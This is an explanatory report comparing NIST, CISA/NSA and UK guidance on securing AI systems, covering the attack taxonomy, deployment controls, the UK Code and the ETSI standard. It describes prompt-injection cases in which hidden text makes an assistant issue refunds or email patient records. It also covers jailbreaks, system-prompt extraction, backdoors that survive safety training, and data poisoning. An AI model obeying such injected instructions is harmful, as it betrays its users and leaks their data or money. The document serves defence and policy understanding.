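# How NIST, CISA and UK guidance prioritise securing AI systems

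## How does securing AI systems differ from defending against attacks that use AI?

Since 2023, US and UK government agencies have published voluntary guidance on protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems from attack. The main US publishers are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The main UK publishers are the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Protecting AI systems is different from defending computers against attackers who use AI, though the two are easy to confuse.

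An online retailer runs an AI assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. An attacker emails it an instruction, written in white text on a white background, to refund every order on a certain account. The assistant processes the white text along with the rest of the message and issues the refunds, although the attacker hasn't guessed a password or broken into a server.

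A haulage firm, by contrast, uses no AI. A criminal uses a language model to find a known flaw in the firm's remote-access software, write the code that exploits it, and draft a payment request in the style of the finance director. The firm loses its files and some of its money.

The retailer suffered an attack on AI, meaning one that targets an AI system's data, model, software or connected tools. The haulage firm suffered an AI-enabled attack, meaning a cyberattack in which the attacker uses AI, whatever the target. The haulage firm needs the same defences it would have needed against a human intruder (patched software, strong logins, backups, a phone call before any large payment), though it may need them sooner because AI makes such attacks quicker and cheaper to mount. Those measures would have done little for the retailer, whose assistant was reading its email as designed. The retailer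 has to limit what the assistant can do in response to text from strangers.

A third activity is using AI for defence, as when a bank runs software that learns the normal pattern of staff logins and flags unusual ones. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, on a project to adapt the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI, treats all three activities as sources of risk. Defensive AI adds risk because the bank's detector is itself another AI system to attack, and an intruder who misleads it can go undetected. NIST also acknowledges that some organisations do not use AI yet, and for them only AI-enabled attacks are currently a concern.

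An attack can meet both definitions, since "attack on AI" refers to the target and "AI-enabled" to the attacker's tools. A criminal who uses a language model to write a thousand versions of the refund email, until one works, has carried out both kinds of attack at once. The two can also happen in sequence, when someone bypasses the limits a developer has placed on a model (NIST calls this misuse enablement) and then uses the model against the haulage firm. Better security at the developer would then have protected the firm, even if it had never bought an AI product.

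Governments recognise this overlap but draw the line in different places. The UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, a 2024 DSIT consultation, covered cyber risks to AI and left risks that stem from AI to other parts of government. Yet the minister, Viscount Camrose, justified the work in the foreword partly by arguing that many other AI risks begin with an insecure system. NIST drew a wider boundary in May 2026, when it gathered more than 400 people to discuss how to handle AI incidents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) bulletin records that the discussion covered cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The wider scope makes sense for an incident team, which often has to respond before it knows which of these it is facing.

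### The parts of an AI system

Most AI systems now in use are trained on data, such as a large body of text for a language model or labelled messages for a spam filter. Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. For example, someone who can add spam labelled as legitimate to a spam filter's training set can teach the filter to let similar messages through. The model is compromised before anyone installs it, and a company that buys a finished model will seldom have seen its training data.

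Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Model theft means obtaining a model without the owner's permission, either by copying the weights or by sending the model many questions and training an imitation on its answers. The owner loses an expensive asset. A thief with the weights can also probe the model for weaknesses and try to remove its safeguards without being observed.

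A model in use works from prompts, which combine the developer's standing instructions with the user's text. A language model receives both as a single stretch of text and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other content. Many systems also add retrieved documents to the prompt, such as web pages, files or emails, to help answer a question. The refund email reached the retailer's assistant this way. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which a third party steers a model by hiding instructions in material it will read.

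The damage a hijacked AI assistant can do depends largely on the tools it can operate, such as payment systems, databases and mailboxes. An assistant that can only write replies will embarrass its owner. One that can issue refunds costs the owner money, and one with access to customer records can leak them.

AI systems run on ordinary computers, with operating systems, networks and login pages. In January, the US government published a request for information on the security of AI agents, which are systems in which a model takes actions through tools (Federal Register, 2026). The request distinguishes weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as flaws in authentication or memory management, from new ones that come from the model itself. It covers only the new ones. The shared weaknesses still matter a good deal, because an intruder who gets past a badly built login page can copy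 the model's weights without knowing any machine learning.

Securing AI therefore requires all the usual computer security work, plus measures specific to AI. In its consultation, DSIT expected organisations that follow its AI code to also meet its separate codes on software and cyber governance. According to the UK government, 47% of organisations that used AI had no cyber security practices specific to it.

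### Who writes the guidance, and for whom

NIST is a non-regulatory agency within the US Department of Commerce. It works with outside parties to develop voluntary standards, guidelines and risk frameworks for AI, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026). It has the broadest readership of the five. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is addressed to those who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems. Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation arranges testing of commercial AI systems and joint research on securing them, according to NIST's (2026) slides for a January workshop.

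The NSA, an intelligence agency that also protects the government's most sensitive networks, writes for a smaller audience. In September 2023 it founded an Artificial Intelligence Security Center to detect and counter weaknesses in AI. The center's first publication was *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the joint deployment guidance of 15 April 2024. NSA (2024) intended it for owners of national security systems and for defence companies that run AI built by others, but said the advice also suits anyone bringing AI into a managed environment, especially where the threat is high.

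CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and critical infrastructure operators defend their networks. It issued the April 2024 guidance jointly with the NSA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's short public notice, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, extended the advice beyond the defence sector to any organisation that deploys and operates AI from an outside developer.

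In Britain, the ministry DSIT handles policy on securing AI, and the NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, supplies the technical expertise. DSIT ran the consultation, commissioned the research and wrote the voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (the UK Code), whose provisions apply to developers and the other firms in the supply chain. DSIT based the Code on the NCSC's 2023 guidelines, and officials from both bodies reviewed each draft of the guide to implementing the Code.

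A fairly small group of people and institutions wrote this guidance. The NCSC co-signed the NSA's guidance, and the current edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) has a co-author from the UK's AI Security Institute. Where the American and British documents agree, it is partly because the same institutions contributed to both, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

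### From the 2023 Guidelines to the 2026 draft

The sequence begins in November 2023, when the NCSC published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with CISA and other partners. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed it. The document organises its advice by the stages of a system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. This modest structure proved useful because it gave later guidance a framework to build on and made clear that security could not wait until a product was finished.

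The NSA and its partners took up the stages of the Guidelines that concern organisations running systems they did not build, and CISA still referred readers to the Guidelines for the rest. DSIT based the UK Code on the whole of the Guidelines, added findings from a risk assessment and a review of existing recommendations, and turned general advice into baseline requirements for particular parties in the supply chain. The 18 signatures also helped, because DSIT wanted a global standard and could start from a text that many governments had already accepted.

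NIST's taxonomy originated separately, in research on adversarial machine learning (the study of attacks that exploit how models learn from and respond to data, and of defences against them). The first edition appeared in January 2024, two months after the Guidelines. According to its abstract, the second edition (NIST, 2025) aims to define terms and classify attacks by the type of learning method, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The taxonomy gives security teams a vocabulary for describing their problem, but they need the other documents for a list of duties.

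After the joint deployment guidance in April 2024, DSIT held an eight-week consultation that ended on 10 July. It published the revised Code on 31 January 2025, and NIST followed with the second edition of the taxonomy in March. Every text up to then had dealt with attacks on AI. The draft Cyber AI Profile (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which NIST opened for comment on 16 December 2025, also covers AI-enabled attacks and AI-enabled defence. The comment period closed on 30 January 2026. NIST held three working sessions in April and May to develop the content and is still reviewing comments, according to the project page.

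The newest document, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is a draft successor to the taxonomy. NIST released it on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. Hamin wrote it with Apostol Vassilev, Alina Oprea, Alie Fordyce and Xander Davies, and all five had worked on the 2025 text. The draft builds on the earlier editions but changes the emphasis. In the bulletin announcing it, NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems and points to a new index for them. In 2023 a typical worry was a chatbot that gave bad answers. Agents can spend money and delete files, so the same weakness in the model now does its owner more harm.

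### How voluntary guidance can bind

None of these documents creates a legal duty. NIST and DSIT both describe their texts as "voluntary", and CISA "encourages" organisations to apply the deployment guidance.

Guidance can still become binding when others adopt it, most clearly through technical standards. When DSIT published the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), it committed to submitting the Code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), an industry standards body, as the basis for a global standard, TS 104 223. It also promised to update the Code to match the standard ETSI agreed. ETSI published the standard in spring 2025. The standard is optional, but it gives buyers a fixed list of requirements that they can cite by number. A hospital buying an AI assistant, for example, can write TS 104 223 into the contract, which makes the requirements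 binding on the supplier who signs it.

Commercial pressure may have the same effect. DSIT hoped developers would advertise that they follow the Code to set themselves apart from competitors. Defence companies have a further reason to listen to the NSA, because the government is also their customer.

### Why NIST now writes "SI"

NIST's recent publications use "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that on 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". NIST's pages show that it complied. Its general topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), was first published under the old term and last modified on 30 September 2026, the day after the signing. The November draft uses "SI systems" throughout its abstract.

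The new label does not imply superhuman ability. Wiley Rein points out that the order keeps the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so it includes spam filters. The National Institutes of Health's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reprints the definition in full, with the word "Super" inserted in square brackets.

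This differs from ordinary usage. As Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and some agencies still write "AI". Older documents also keep their wording unless an agency chooses to amend them, so a NIST project page headed "Cyber SI Profile" links to a draft called "Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence". The meaning could still change, because the order also calls for a proposed new legal definition. Wiley Rein warns that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards. The UK Code and the ETSI standard based on it both use "AI". For now, "SI" in an American document and "AI" in a British one refer to the same technology, and "AI" covers both here.

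## What attacks on AI systems does NIST describe, and how well can they be stopped?

The attack on the retailer's assistant has a precise place in NIST's taxonomy. In the 2025 edition, NIST classifies attacks along five dimensions:

- System type: predictive AI, which labels or scores things (a spam filter, a face recogniser), or generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.
- Life-cycle stage: training, when the model learns from data, or deployment, when people use it.
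- Goals: stopping the system from working (an availability breakdown), making it produce results that suit the attacker (an integrity violation), or extracting confidential information (a privacy compromise). For generative AI, NIST adds misuse enablement, the bypassing of a developer's limits on what a model will do.
- Capabilities: what the attacker can reach or change, such as the training data, the model, the source code, or only the box where users type their queries.
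- Knowledge: full knowledge of the system ("white-box"), almost none ("black-box"), or something in between ("grey-box").

The refund email attacked a generative system in deployment. It was an integrity violation, because it made the assistant carry out the attacker's aims. The attacker needed no inside knowledge, only what NIST calls resource control, the ability to alter material that the model will process. Different hidden text could have made the assistant send out customers' addresses (a privacy compromise) or stop looking up orders (an availability breakdown). Since the retailer can't know what a sender intends, a sensible place to start is limiting what an incoming email can make the assistant do.

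NIST leaves out flaws that cause failures without an attacker, and break-ins to the servers that an AI system runs on, which older security taxonomies cover.

### Attacks on predictive AI

In an evasion attack, someone alters the input to a finished model so that the model misclassifies it. Researchers have put black and white stickers on road signs to defeat a sign detector, and printed spectacle frames that make a face recognition system identify the wearer as someone else. One explanation is that classifiers rely on statistical patterns that mean nothing to a person. An attacker with white-box access can calculate which small changes will affect the model's output most. Without that access, an attacker can still find changes that work by trial and error, typically in fewer than 1,000 queries.

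Criminals usually use simpler methods. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. The identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks. A defence that withstands only tiny, carefully calculated changes would miss many of these attacks.

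NIST considers three defences against evasion promising. Adversarial training adds manipulated examples, correctly labelled, to the training data. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. For some inputs, this provably prevents changes below a certain size from altering the answer. Formal verification proves mathematically that small changes cannot alter the model's output, but it doesn't yet scale to large models. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing usually make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

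Other defences have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 published defences with adaptive attacks designed for each defence. Many developers had tested their defences only against weaker attacks. A high score against known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will withstand new ones.

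Poisoning happens earlier, during training. Some attackers want to make the whole model useless. Researchers showed they could do this to a spam filter by training it on junk mail padded with long runs of ordinary words, which made it block more legitimate messages. The owner will usually notice this kind of attack because the filter's accuracy falls. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs, while a backdoor changes it on any input that contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. An ordinary accuracy test may miss both, because the model can behave normally on all other inputs.

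Defenders can search the training data for odd examples or try to reconstruct the backdoor's trigger. Most of these methods were built for image classifiers and fixed triggers, and two of the data-cleaning methods failed against backdoors in malware classifiers. Poisoning is hard in practice because it requires some control over training. The real cases NIST lists all involved systems that kept learning from the public, which gave strangers some of that control. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in 2016 after less than 24 hours of conversation with Twitter users, and attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to retrain its spam filter.

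Privacy attacks work through a model's answers. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data, which is sensitive in itself if the data came from patients with a rare disease. The simplest version checks whether the model's error on the record is below a threshold. If it is, the record was probably in the training data, because training reduces a model's error on the examples it learns from. Other privacy attacks reconstruct training data or estimate what share of it has some attribute. Model extraction is model theft through queries. An exact copy is impossible, but an imitation that performs about as well can help an attacker plan a white-box attack on the original.

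### Differential privacy: a guarantee and its price

Differential privacy is one of the few defences with a rigorous guarantee. It limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the output of a computation on many people's data. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

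Changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. NIST describes δ as the probability that information leaks by accident. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

Suppose a health agency wants to publish how many people in a town have a certain disease. Adding or removing one person changes the true count by at most 1. The agency adds random noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero) with scale 1/ε. Adding or removing one person then changes the probability density of any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, this limit is about 1.11, so the figure reveals very little about any one resident, but it is off by 10 on average. With ε = 1, the average error falls to 1, but the limit rises to about 2.72.

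The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release. Since e^19.61 is about 3.3 × 10^8, the guarantee allows one person's record to make a result about 330 million times more likely. Leaving δ aside, an attacker who starts with odds of a million to one against a guess about someone's record could in principle end with odds of about 330 to 1 in favour. This is a worst-case limit, and the real leakage may be far lower, but at this setting the formal guarantee offers little reassurance by itself. NIST also recommends auditing, in which testers plant distinctive fake records in the data and measure how easily an attacker can detect them.

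Differential privacy protects the individual records used in training, but it does not prevent model extraction, because an attacker can train an imitation on a model's answers without learning about any of those records. Owners can limit queries or look for suspicious ones, but NIST warns that determined attackers with enough resources can bypass both measures.

### Attacks on generative AI

The main classes of attack also apply to generative AI, where the supply chain gives attackers more places to interfere. Developers of large language models collect text from so many websites that no single organisation controls all of it. Some publishers of training data distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, and an attacker can buy some of those domains and replace what is there. A publisher can guard against this by issuing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint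 that reveals any later change. This does not help if the file was already malicious when the publisher recorded the hash.

Many companies also build on models that someone else trained. Researchers have planted backdoors that survived further training by the buyer and additional safety training. A buyer can't inspect a model's weights for hidden flaws the way a programmer can often audit source code. NIST suggests treating models as untrusted components and limiting the damage their outputs can do.

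In a direct prompting attack, the user is the attacker. The user may want to extract confidential material, such as the developer's standing instructions. In one set of experiments, a few fixed queries recovered more than 60% of such instructions for some combinations of model and dataset. The goal may also be misuse enablement, which fits awkwardly into traditional computer security because the model does what its user wants and the harm may fall on an outsider, such as the haulage firm. NIST includes it because people use much the same techniques to bypass restrictions, whatever the restrictions are for. NIST can therefore classify the techniques without deciding which uses are harmful. Safety training can fail because it covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can handle, and because it competes with the model's training to follow instructions.

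Developers respond with more safety training, filters that check prompts and answers, and monitoring that lets them ban abusive users. These measures are useful, but a filter built on a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. Some developers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models, but researchers have been able to extract knowledge that was supposedly removed.

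The user is often the victim of indirect prompt injection. A malicious email could make someone's AI assistant forward their private messages or send the same email to everyone in their address book.

### The argument over SQL injection

Indirect prompt injection works because data and instructions reach the model in one channel, which NIST likens to the flaw behind SQL injection. For example, if a website looks up orders by pasting whatever a customer types into a database command, an attacker can type database code instead of an order number, and the database may run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

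In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. He pointed out that a database handles commands and stored values differently, so programmers have a boundary to enforce. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can mark the untrusted text or train the model to prioritise their own instructions. Both make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither creates a boundary that the model is bound to respect, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

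If the retailer accepts that prompt injection is a permanent weakness, it will restrict the assistant, but if it expects a fix like parameterised queries, it may buy a product marketed as stopping prompt injection and then let the assistant issue refunds freely. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't issue refunds, so an assistant handling a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. This makes the assistant less useful. For some jobs the remaining risk will still be too high, and David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for those jobs.

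NIST compares the causes of prompt injection and SQL injection but does not promise the same fix for both, so the disagreement with NIST is narrower than it looks. Its 2025 edition also advises designing systems on the assumption that prompt injection can succeed, for example by using several models with different permissions, or by letting a model deal with untrusted sources only through a tightly defined interface. Still, security staff who know SQL injection well may hear the comparison and expect the same fix to work. Websites took about a decade of breaches to adopt the known defence against SQL injection, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches now that developers are adding generative AI to most applications.

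### How far the defences can be trusted

NIST acknowledges that widely used machine learning algorithms lack security proofs comparable to those in cryptography, where researchers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. People adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

NIST also cites proofs that some defences cannot be complete. One shows that no model-based detector can block every forbidden output. Another concerns alignment, the training that steers a model away from unwanted behaviour. It shows that if any probability of the behaviour remains after training, some prompt can trigger it.

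*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) cites work by Zou and colleagues (2025) in which prompt-based attacks on agents succeeded almost every time. NIST warns that evaluations can underestimate what an attacker with more time or luck would find, and that researchers often test defences under different assumptions, which makes their results hard to compare. It still recommends adversarial testing, because fixing easily found weaknesses will deter attackers who lack the skill or patience to find harder ones.

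### What the June 2026 proof establishes

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, developed the proof, and the journal version, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), appeared in IEEE Security & Privacy in May. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement.

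Vassilev's preprint represents the guardrails as a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and approves the statement only if it is true and the proof holds. The main version assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of any length. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Choose a number n, and take a prompt x from the set that the policy blocks. Consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
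2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt with harmless text. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for some prompt. A program could then work through every prompt and every possible proof, and output the first prompt that the checker confirmed.
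4. That program would be short. It needs a fixed block of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits (20 bits for a million). For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement.

A second version covers real systems, which limit prompt length. It realistically assumes that an organisation has far fewer guardrails than there are possible adversarial prompts.

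This result supports NIST's headline less well than the announcement suggests. The statement that the checker can't confirm is about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, and the prompt even comes from the set that the policy already blocks. A guardrail can refuse a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it, and a system that refused everything would be useless but impossible to jailbreak. The proof does show that any checker will be unable to confirm some truths about prompts, but it would take a further argument to show that a harmful prompt will always get through a useful system.

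Vassilev points to the ambiguity of language. A question about how people break the encryption used by banks could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the wording may not show which. The alignment result that NIST cited in 2025 also applies more directly to harmful prompts than the Gödel argument does. The practical conclusion therefore has support even if the new proof alone doesn't establish it.

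The conclusion is that organisations should stop treating AI security as a job they can finish. Vassilev's proof doesn't show how to find the prompts that get through, so attackers have to search for them, and may have to search again after each update to the guardrails. NIST recommends constant red-teaming (testing by people who play the attacker), continuous updates based on what the testers find, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. The theorem doesn't establish whether defenders can raise the cost that far, which is an economic question. David C's warning about filters for known bad phrases gives some reason for doubt, since an attacker can reword a prompt endlessly. Limiting the damage is the safest of the three investments because it helps even against an attack that nobody has seen before.

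### How the taxonomy has changed

The basic classification has changed little since the January 2024 edition, whose abstract arranged attacks in much the same way. Two authors joined the original four for the March 2025 edition, one from the US AI Safety Institute and one from the UK's AI Security Institute. This edition also draws on newer research, such as AgentHarm, a late-2024 benchmark of harmful behaviour by AI agents, but its section on agent security is only two paragraphs long. There, NIST warns that a successful injection can lead to stolen data or malicious code running on the owner's system, and describes research on agents as "still in its early stages".

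When it released that edition, NIST planned to update the taxonomy every year. The next draft, SP 2400-102, took almost 20 months. Hamin and the other authors kept the same conceptual hierarchy but made agents a central topic, where the earlier edition had only a short section on them. According to NIST's announcement, the draft covers defences for agentic systems as well as attacks, and its new index lets other documents refer to individual agentic attacks. The draft is still open for comment, so NIST may revise it.

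## What do the joint deployment guidance and the UK Code ask organisations to do?

Two documents list duties that organisations can set against the attacks in NIST's taxonomy. The joint deployment guidance of April 2024 is a technical checklist for organisations that run a model. The UK Code of January 2025 divides duties among the model's developer, the organisation running it and whoever controls its data.

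### The joint deployment guidance

The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is for organisations that use their own premises or a private cloud to run AI systems built by someone else, especially where the systems are valuable and the threat is high. It does not cover an office whose staff log in to a chatbot hosted by its maker, because the maker deploys the chatbot. The agencies arrange their advice in three stages.

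An organisation should first secure the environment in which the system will run. Whoever is responsible for the organisation's cyber security should also be responsible for the AI system's. The organisation should require the developer to supply a threat model (an account of how someone might attack the system) and plan its defences accordingly. The model should run in an isolated container or virtual machine, behind a firewall that allows only approved connections. The agencies recommend a "zero trust" approach, which means assuming that an intruder has already got in or will get in. The organisation therefore needs a quick way to block a suspicious user, or to cut every inbound connection to the model in a major incident.

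The next stage is to protect the system continuously. The NSA and its partners treat models as software, which may contain malicious code. Before loading an imported model onto its main network, an organisation should inspect it in a separate secure zone, confirm its origin with digital signatures or checksums, and scan it for malicious code. The agencies recommend AI-specific scanners only "if and when available". Even a good scanner may miss a backdoor in the weights. Once the model is running, the organisation should validate and sanitise all inputs, and log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors. It should also be able to return quickly to the last version known to be good.

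The third stage is secure operation and maintenance. Administrators should log in with multifactor authentication from workstations reserved for privileged work. Outside experts should try to break into the system before it goes live. Staff should watch for drift in the data and for frequent or repetitive inputs, which can be a sign of an automated attack. A new version of the model needs a full evaluation before it replaces the old one. The agencies also recommend keeping backups, particularly of logs, that nobody can alter, because an intruder may try to erase the evidence.

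Most of these controls would suit any valuable server, and the agencies deliberately align them with the general security goals that CISA and NIST recommend to all organisations. A security team can therefore start with skills it already has. But the agencies give much more detail on who may access the model than on what the model may do to other systems. Limits on the model's actions matter more than access controls when an attack arrives in an ordinary email.

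### Who does what under the UK Code

DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles in five phases: design (four principles), development (five), deployment (one), maintenance (two) and end of life (one). It assigns most of the duties to three groups:

- Developers create or adapt a model or system. They must test it before release, record where they obtained public training data, and publish cryptographic hashes so that others can check that the model's components are authentic.
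- System operators build a model or system into their infrastructure. They must test it before deployment, log what the system and its users do, and tell users how it will handle their data.
- Data custodians control permissions for the data and look after its integrity. They must ensure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of the data used to train it.

An organisation can belong to more than one group. For example, a hospital that buys a model and trains it further on its own records is both an operator and a developer. The Code also covers end-users, mostly as people the other groups must inform and protect.

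An operator who reads only the deployment phase of the UK Code will miss most of their duties. That phase covers informing and supporting users, while access control, suppliers and testing come under development. Searching the Code by role is therefore safer.

DSIT marks each provision as a requirement ("shall") or a recommendation ("should"). The Code is voluntary, but DSIT expects any organisation that claims to follow it to meet at least every "shall". For example, an operator that hires an outside provider must carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider follows the Code. The operator must also test a system before deployment. It should use independent testers, but could still claim to follow the Code if its own staff ran the tests.

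Some requirements leave plenty of room for judgement. Operators "shall" apply controls to the risks they find, but may take account of cost and their own tolerance for risk. DSIT commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the firm Kainos, to make the provisions more concrete. His *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* applies them to four cases: a chatbot built on someone else's model, a fraud detector, a large model provider, and a small organisation releasing an open model. He scales the advice to each. A large enterprise might put its threat models through formal approval, while the small organisation uses free diagram tools and records its risk assessments on a wiki page. Organisations may also meet the provisions in ways he doesn't list.

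Both documents exclude some parties. The joint guidance does not apply to customers of a hosted AI service, whereas the Code treats an organisation that uses only third-party AI components as a likely system operator. DSIT excludes academics who build systems purely for research from the Code. It also does not expect the Code to cover vendors that sell models without developing or deploying them, though its separate codes on software and governance probably cover them. A hospital that buys from such a vendor may therefore need to get its security information from the developer.

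### What the consultation changed

DSIT extended its consultation deadline from 10 July to 9 August 2024. DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) reports 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the 116 who answered the main question, 80% supported a voluntary code leading to a global standard, 11% opposed it and 9% didn't know. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Respondents chose to take part, and some were trade bodies speaking for many members, so the percentages don't measure opinion across the industry.

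Some opponents saw no need for a new standard. DSIT replied that it would keep working with other standards bodies, but preferred ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. Other opponents wanted mandatory requirements at once, and DSIT replied by citing the scale of support for its own plan. That reply is weak, because respondents who welcomed a voluntary code might have welcomed a compulsory one too. DSIT's better argument, made elsewhere in the response and supported by some respondents, is that regulation would burden smaller companies.

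Many respondents asked for more detail. Only 45% thought the draft had enough to improve security, while 32% did not, and DSIT wrongly described the 45% as a majority. DSIT commissioned the implementation guide in response, but added no further sub-provisions to the Code because it did not want to make it prescriptive. It also cut back the testing requirements after some respondents found them too detailed and noted that there was no agreed international framework for red-teaming. DSIT rejected requests to cover ethics, bias and safety because it wanted to limit the Code to security.

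Other changes added duties. After the consultation, DSIT added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models, to the draft's 12. It also added the provision on protecting confidential model weights. DSIT reported upgrading the provision on continuous monitoring from "should" to "shall", but the published Code still has "should".

### From the Code to a European standard

ETSI (2025) counted 72 items under the 13 principles when it published TS 104 223 in April 2025. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), adopted on 8 December 2025, turned that specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223, which ETSI (2026) announced on 14 January 2026. A buyer who wants the current text in a contract would need to cite EN 304 223.

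National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), the Estonian edition, took effect early, on 31 December 2025, and the Slovenian edition of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) followed on 6 January 2026. National adoption doesn't make the standard law, and EVS lists no related directive or regulation.

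In January 2026, the trade association techUK expected the promised update to the Code "soon" (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*), but in May the UK government page for the Code still listed no update since 31 January 2025. The delay probably matters little in practice, because the Code's provisions are nearly identical to those in the ETSI standard. The numbering differs, so the Code's provision 5.4.2, on weights, is 5.2.1-4.2 in the standard.

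### Vaults or "proportionate protections"

The two documents differ most on model weights. The NSA and its partners describe them as a particularly critical component, because they embody the computing power, data and technical refinements that went into training. They recommend several layers of protection:

- Only a small set of privileged users should have access to the weights, under two-person control, so that nobody can act alone.
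- The organisation should encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for guarding keys.
- It should "aggressively isolate" the storage, for example in a protected vault or a separate, highly restricted part of the network.
- Where feasible, it should disable hardware communication features it doesn't need and guard against side channels, such as signals that leak from the equipment as it works.

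The Code covers the same subject in one sentence, which states that developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where training data or weights could be confidential. That provision does not mention operators, but another requires both developers and operators to find appropriate ways to secure their models. For the large model provider, Sotiropoulos recommends isolated storage in a dedicated enclave and cites the joint guidance as his source. The British advice for the most valuable models therefore draws partly on the American-led guidance.

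DSIT's flexible wording suits a code with such a broad audience. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so a vault would not keep them secret, although the operator still needs to prevent tampering. Secrecy matters more for a model trained further on patient records, because an attacker may be able to extract some of those records from it. But a supplier can call almost any arrangement "proportionate", so a buyer with something to lose would do better to copy the specific controls from the joint guidance into its contract. Vaults also protect only stored copies of the weights, and a computer has to load the weights before the model can answer anything. That is one reason the agencies also want strict controls on the interfaces and the servers.

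### A hospital receives a letter

Suppose a hospital buys a language model and runs it on its own servers. The model reads incoming referral letters, summarises them for the booking staff and suggests how urgently each patient needs an appointment. It can search patient records and send email. One letter arrives as a PDF with a line of white text containing an instruction to attach the last ten patients' records to the model's reply.

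Both documents apply because the hospital runs someone else's system on its own premises. Under the joint guidance, the hospital would have asked the developer for a threat model, which ought to mention indirect prompt injection. Under the Code, the developer must tell the hospital about threats it can't resolve, and the hospital must pass the warning on to its staff. Sotiropoulos gives nearly the same example, in which an application that summarises documents may be vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, so its operators need to know about the risk and can introduce checks on PDFs.

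Many of the expensive controls don't help against this attack. The hospital may have inspected the model in a separate zone and stored its weights in a vault, but the attacker neither altered the model nor tried to steal it. The firewall lets the letter in because the system is meant to receive letters.

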